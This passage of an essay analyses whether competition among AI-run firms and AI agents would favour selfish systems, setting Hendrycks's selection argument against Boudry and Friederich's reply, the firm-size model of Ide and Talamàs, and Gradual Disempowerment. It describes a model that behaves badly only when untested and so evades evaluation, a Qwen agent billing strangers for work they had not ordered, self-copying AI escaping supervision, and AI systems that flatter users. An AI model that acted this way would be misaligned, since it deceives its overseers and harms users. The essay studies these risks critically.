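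Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that the prices of AI output and AI chip rental had moved in opposite directions during the year. In November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess supply of chips. Cheap chips would let firms with good agents expand faster while the excess lasted.

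### A slower history, told from 2041

*Looking back from 2041* is a fictional history of automated companies, which its author offers as a possibility, not a prediction. Its companies record how they do each task, rearrange the work into forms that software handles well, and automate it one piece at a time. None of them copies a star employee. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. By the mid-2030s, specialized AI systems advise companies on what to automate next. Later in the decade, firms that were slow to adopt the technology begin to go bankrupt because they can't match their rivals' prices.

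The story's date for the first such companies already looks too late. Polsia and Skyfall had AI-run businesses in 2026, though these had human owners and unimpressive or unproven results, which fits the story's description of such companies as gimmicks.

In the story, the economy also drifts towards giant firms. The largest companies have the most data on which management practices work, so they are best placed to start new companies. Regulators break them up more readily than in the past because a split reduces efficiency less than it used to. This is plausible, since each half of a divided company could keep a full set of the agents and their files. But the halves would then start out nearly identical, so selection between them would have little effect until they changed. Some governments in the story support a variety of management software for fear that one fault could hit every firm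 at once, while other countries end up with only one system.

### Ide and Talamàs's model of firm size

Those forecasts rely on stories and analogies, whereas Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, built a mathematical model. People in it differ in knowledge and meet problems of varying difficulty. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who try every problem first. More knowledgeable people become solvers, who help when a worker is stuck. The standard version of this model gives the number of workers that one solver can support:

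workers per solver = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

Here z is the share of problems a worker can solve alone, and h is the time a solver needs per question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends per problem. If h is 0.25, a solver can support eight workers who each solve 50% of their problems, ten who solve 60%, or 20 who solve 80%.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, which all have the same knowledge and which any firm can run on rented computing power. If the agents know about as much as human workers, the best solvers switch to supporting AI workers, and the best human workers become solvers. The remaining human workers need more help, and firms become smaller and less productive. If the agents know as much as human solvers, the weakest solvers return to routine work, the average worker needs less help, and firms become larger and more productive.

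Better AI therefore doesn't always make firms bigger. But the model can't test Patel's forecast, because human time limits its firms, and Patel's firms employ no humans. It also describes the economy after everyone has adjusted, so it doesn't predict how fast one firm might displace another.

### What the forecasts assume

| Forecast | Copying | Variety | Feedback | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
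| Hanson | Exact copies of people, with a few tweaks | About 1,000 originals, with different training | Competitive markets that quickly remove weak firms | Fewer and larger firms, hiring from about 1,000 clans |
| Shulman | Exact copies, often deleted and restarted | Many trial copies in training, but shared values | Tests of the copies, and competition for computers | A few groups of copies, which might unite |
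| Patel | Exact copies of workers, managers and teams, which also merge what they learn | Specialized copies and competing departments | Profits and losses | Much larger firms, possibly one |
| *Looking back from 2041* | Recorded procedures and management software | Depends on whether governments support rival systems | Prices, data on past practice, and lawsuits | Drift towards giants, which regulators reverse |
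| Ide and Talamàs | Every firm can rent the same agents | People differ, but AI agents don't | None, because the model has no trial and error | Many firms, whose size depends on how much the AI knows |

The number of firms depends largely on whether the best AI workers belong to one company or are for rent. If rivals can rent the same model on the same day, no firm can take over a market just by copying its staff. Patel expects the advantage to come from private data and designs instead, such as the driving records behind Tesla's self-driving software. Most firms rent their models in late 2026, which favours Ide and Talamàs's assumption. An AI developer could change that by keeping its best model for its own businesses, leaving its rivals with nothing equivalent to copy.

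## Hendrycks's argument about what stronger selection would favour

Hanson and Patel expect competition among copied workers to remove bad methods quickly. But selection spreads whatever gets copied most, and people may not like the result. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition among companies and armies will probably fill the world with AI systems whose behaviour helps them spread at people's expense.

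### The premises

Hendrycks begins with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Yudkowsky's list for corporations is stricter because it also requires accurate copying over many rounds.

Hendrycks expects AI systems to differ because companies will adapt them to their own needs. One company may tell its agents never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells them not to get caught. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and training methods, and because agents can imitate one another. Some systems spread faster than others because companies keep or copy whatever works. For example, after users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, Microsoft eventually moved its own browser to the technology Chrome uses.

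The argument depends on two more premises. The first is that selection will become strong enough to outweigh designers' intentions. If a company's agents make good decisions for a year, its managers will be tempted to stop checking them, and a rival that keeps checking will be slower. The second is that selection favours selfish systems. An agent willing to break a rule has more options than one that isn't, so it does better whenever breaking the rule helps it and nobody notices.

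### Selection without motives

Hendrycks's argument does not require an AI system to want anything. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information, such as its code or design, at the expense of others. A parasite called the lancet liver fluke is selfish in this sense, though it has no intentions. It makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow will eat both.

Suppose a company has two equally good agents. It can switch one off in a minute, but the other handles payroll, stock and customer accounts, and removing it would take months. At the next budget cut, the manager switches off the first one. If thousands of companies do the same, the agents still in use will be hard to switch off, though no agent tried to survive and no manager wanted that outcome. Similarly, accuracy collapsed in the simulated market that charged agents for text, although nobody wanted wrong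 answers.

But Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is very broad. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that a cocker spaniel's genes are selfish in the same sense, because they spread by making dogs that people find cute. A parent's care for a child also spreads the parent's genes, and it is still real care. An AI system that cared about its users might spread because they liked it and kept it. Hendrycks therefore also has to show that the traits that spread will be harmful, which depends on what people reward.

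### Which premises depend on speed

| Premise | Does it depend on the speed of selection? | Effect of cheap copying |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems differ | No | Weakens it, because many agents share a model and often a configuration |
| New systems resemble successful old ones | No | Strengthens it, because files copy exactly |
| Some systems spread faster because of their traits | Partly, because it takes time for traits to outweigh luck | Strengthens it, because a firm can put a good agent into every opening at once |
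| Selection outweighs designers' intentions | Yes | Strengthens it through more rounds, but weakens it through less variety |
| Selection favours selfish systems | No | Little direct effect |

Hendrycks writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. A million generations in 80 years is one every 42 minutes, which is easily possible for software. But selection requires evidence about which version did better. If collecting that evidence takes two weeks, as it often does for an online shop, 80 years allow about 2,100 rounds of selection.

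Rounds of selection can be much faster if people judge agents by something they see at once, such as whether an answer sounds confident. Hendrycks lists both being useful and appearing useful among the traits that may help an AI system spread. Faster selection should favour appearing useful, because evidence of real usefulness takes longer to collect.

Hendrycks also cites the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation, so a thousand rounds of selection among identical agents would change nothing. He expects successful agents to make varied offspring instead of clones, since a rival that found one weakness could beat every clone. But firms usually make exact copies of agents, because that is the cheapest way to get a worker they already trust.

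### One round of sorting or many

Selection can make an existing trait common in one round, but it takes many rounds to build a complex trait. Suppose a sales agent's quality depends on 20 yes-or-no design choices, each of which helps a little if made correctly. If a firm tries 1,000 random designs, the best will typically have about 17 choices right, and there is only a 0.1% chance that any has all 20. If the firm then makes 1,000 exact copies of the best one, another round of selection can't improve the design because the copies are all the same.

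If the firm instead changes one random choice in each copy, about 150 of the copies will improve. If it keeps the best copy each time, it should have all 20 choices right after about three more rounds, having tried roughly 4,000 designs. Finding the same design in a single round would take about a million tries. The gains accumulate only if the copies keep the 17 choices that were already right.

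Yudkowsky's case against corporate evolution concerns this slow accumulation. In the comments under *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that a self-copying robot without a working off switch could take over in one step. If there are a million ordinary robots and that robot's descendants double every day, they will outnumber the others in 20 days. Bostrom also cited a case from Robin Hanson's work on space settlement, in which colonizers that burn up shared resources are very rare at first but eventually dominate the frontier.

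Bostrom's objection is stronger for AI agents than for firms, because a language model has already learned from human writing how people cheat. The Qwen agent that billed strangers for work they had not ordered did not need many rounds of selection to learn to do so. If the billing had made money, an owner who copied the most profitable agent would have spread the practice in one round. So the small number of rounds that firms have gone through offers little protection against harmful behaviour that a model can already produce.

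### Developers as breeders

Boudry and Friederich's main reply is that AI systems resemble domesticated animals, because people decide which ones reproduce. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones breed. Dogs meet Lewontin's three conditions just as wild animals do, so we can't predict from those conditions alone which traits will spread. Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

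Hendrycks partly anticipated this. In his view, a breeder under competitive pressure has little freedom to choose, because a company that avoids selfish traits may lose to one that doesn't. He therefore counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. This seems too strong, since a company whose customers want an honest assistant gains by breeding for honesty. But he is right that what matters is which traits competition rewards, whoever selects them.

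Boudry and Friederich also accept that domesticated animals can be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and armies may breed AI systems to kill. Farmers who knew nothing of genetics sometimes bred poisonous potatoes by accident, and AI developers understand the inner workings of their models little better than those farmers understood genetics.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) extends the breeding argument. It argues that AI systems survive by being useful, so selection should make them submissive, and that the likely danger is flattery that confirms users' unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks also warns of models that tell people what they want to hear, but he and the paper disagree about whether anything would push AI systems towards seeking power.

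Breeders can also select only on traits they can observe. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen cars that ran cleanly during emissions tests but polluted on the road. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 79 behave well, 20 behave badly in ways that a test can detect, and one behaves badly only when it is not being tested. A test that catches 95% of the 20 leaves 81 models, including the one that behaves badly only outside tests. A developer who picks one of the 81 at random has about a 1.2% chance of choosing that model, and would then copy it to every customer.

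Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent must already have selfish aims in order to hide them, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. For the process to be truly Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without its designers responding. This is a good objection to the idea that selfishness evolves gradually, but it does not rule out a single round of sorting, in which training produces the hidden fault and selection fails to remove it.

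### Who keeps the breeders in charge?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would become selfish in one case, if they "go feral" and copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision. A company without human members, which Shawn Bayern thinks American law may allow, could come close to this if its program also determined when it founded new companies.

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized Hendrycks for arguing only in words, although evolutionary biology has many mathematical models. Researchers have since supplied some for AI. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models systems that design their successors. At first, people decide which systems get computing power, and therefore which lineages grow. In the model, AI systems don't communicate with each other, and their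 designs don't adapt to how people behave.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines how long people would keep choosing well. In its model, AI systems benefit from serving people as long as the systems depend on them, and people can encourage this by directing their support to the systems that serve them. But this takes effort from those who give the support while everyone shares the benefit, so people who leave the effort to others do better. The practice survives only if enough people already take part. Systems that can grow without human help make the problem worse, because they gradually outnumber those that need it.

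The same difficulty appears in the Price equation, where selection favours a trait only if its carriers do better than others. Yudkowsky's example is a "Frodo gene" that makes its carrier save the whole species. The gene doesn't become more common, because everyone benefits equally. Similarly, a firm that pays to prevent an accident that would have ruined its whole industry gains no advantage over its competitors unless buyers or the law reward it.

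### Buyers, courts and regulators

Competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and an airline that neglects safety can lose its passengers or go bankrupt. Pan Am's collapse followed a 1988 bombing that exposed serious security failures and led to expensive settlements. Boudry and Friederich also cite nuclear power, which is now among the safest sources of energy, although critics expected competition to make it more dangerous. Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, where US deaths fell by 95% in 20 years.

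The comparison is limited because engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, while a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has listed. Boudry and Friederich concede this, but they think a system with so many uses will also be tested in many ways, none of which would reward a drive to dominate.

The speed of selection matters because regulators have to keep up with it. Suppose firms that break a rule grow 5% a year faster than honest ones, and the authorities close any they catch. Rule-breaking then becomes less common only if the authorities catch more than about one offender in 21 each year. If AI staff let offenders grow 5% faster every week, the authorities would have to catch one in 21 every week, or about 92% a year. Identical copies would make enforcement easier, since a fault that a court finds in one agent is probably present in all the others, and the developer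 can correct them together.

### Keeping a good trait in place

Exact copying can also preserve the traits that people choose. A developer can compute a checksum, a short number that changes if any part of a file changes, and refuse to run a copy whose checksum is wrong. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested this as a less demanding alternative to encrypting a machine's building instructions. Another replied that a damaged checking program might let a mutant keep working, whereas a machine with a damaged decryption program could not read its instructions. A third thought encryption would be a handicap in competition, because the machine has to keep decoding and can't adapt.

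Checks catch errors only in the parts they cover. Yudkowsky compared errors outside the protected instructions to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Errors in an AI agent's memory can spread in a similar way. If one of Polsia's agents saved a misleading sales tactic in the shared file, other agents could adopt it even with perfect copies of the model. Yudkowsky expected such errors to have little effect on how fast a nanodevice reproduces, but a sales tactic can easily change how fast a firm grows.

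### Institutions that stop needing people

Even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, competition could leave people with little influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

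If AI systems do the work, companies depend less on people. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that does not, and investors will prefer staff that can be copied for the price of computing power. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to software. Firms may stop training people for jobs they expect AI to do, which makes the switch to AI harder to avoid.

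The loss of human jobs to AI weakens the reply that buyers and regulators will select good systems. People who lose their wages have less to spend, so they have less influence on the market. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and those companies can use their money to influence the rules. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar change in culture. Ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, but an ideology spread by AI systems could outlast the people it harms.

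They expect organizations that resist these pressures to be displaced eventually, but don't estimate how fast. Bankruptcy alone would probably take a long time to displace them, since even the young technology firms that Hannan and colleagues studied failed at a rate of only about 4% a year. Imitation could be much quicker, because managers who see a rival save money can copy it before their own firm fails. The pressure to hand over whole companies seems modest for now, given the seven agents that earned nothing in 72 hours.

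People might also respond before they lose much influence. Owners could share AI profits through taxes or public funds, which would let people keep buying things without wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people comfortable, but people's share of economic decisions might still shrink. The researchers think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that both assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose control. That assumption may be wrong, because AI development needs chip factories, power grids and reliable contracts. If failing institutions damaged these, progress might slow and give people time to recover. But institutions could also keep the factories running while serving people badly, and then nothing would interrupt the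 process.
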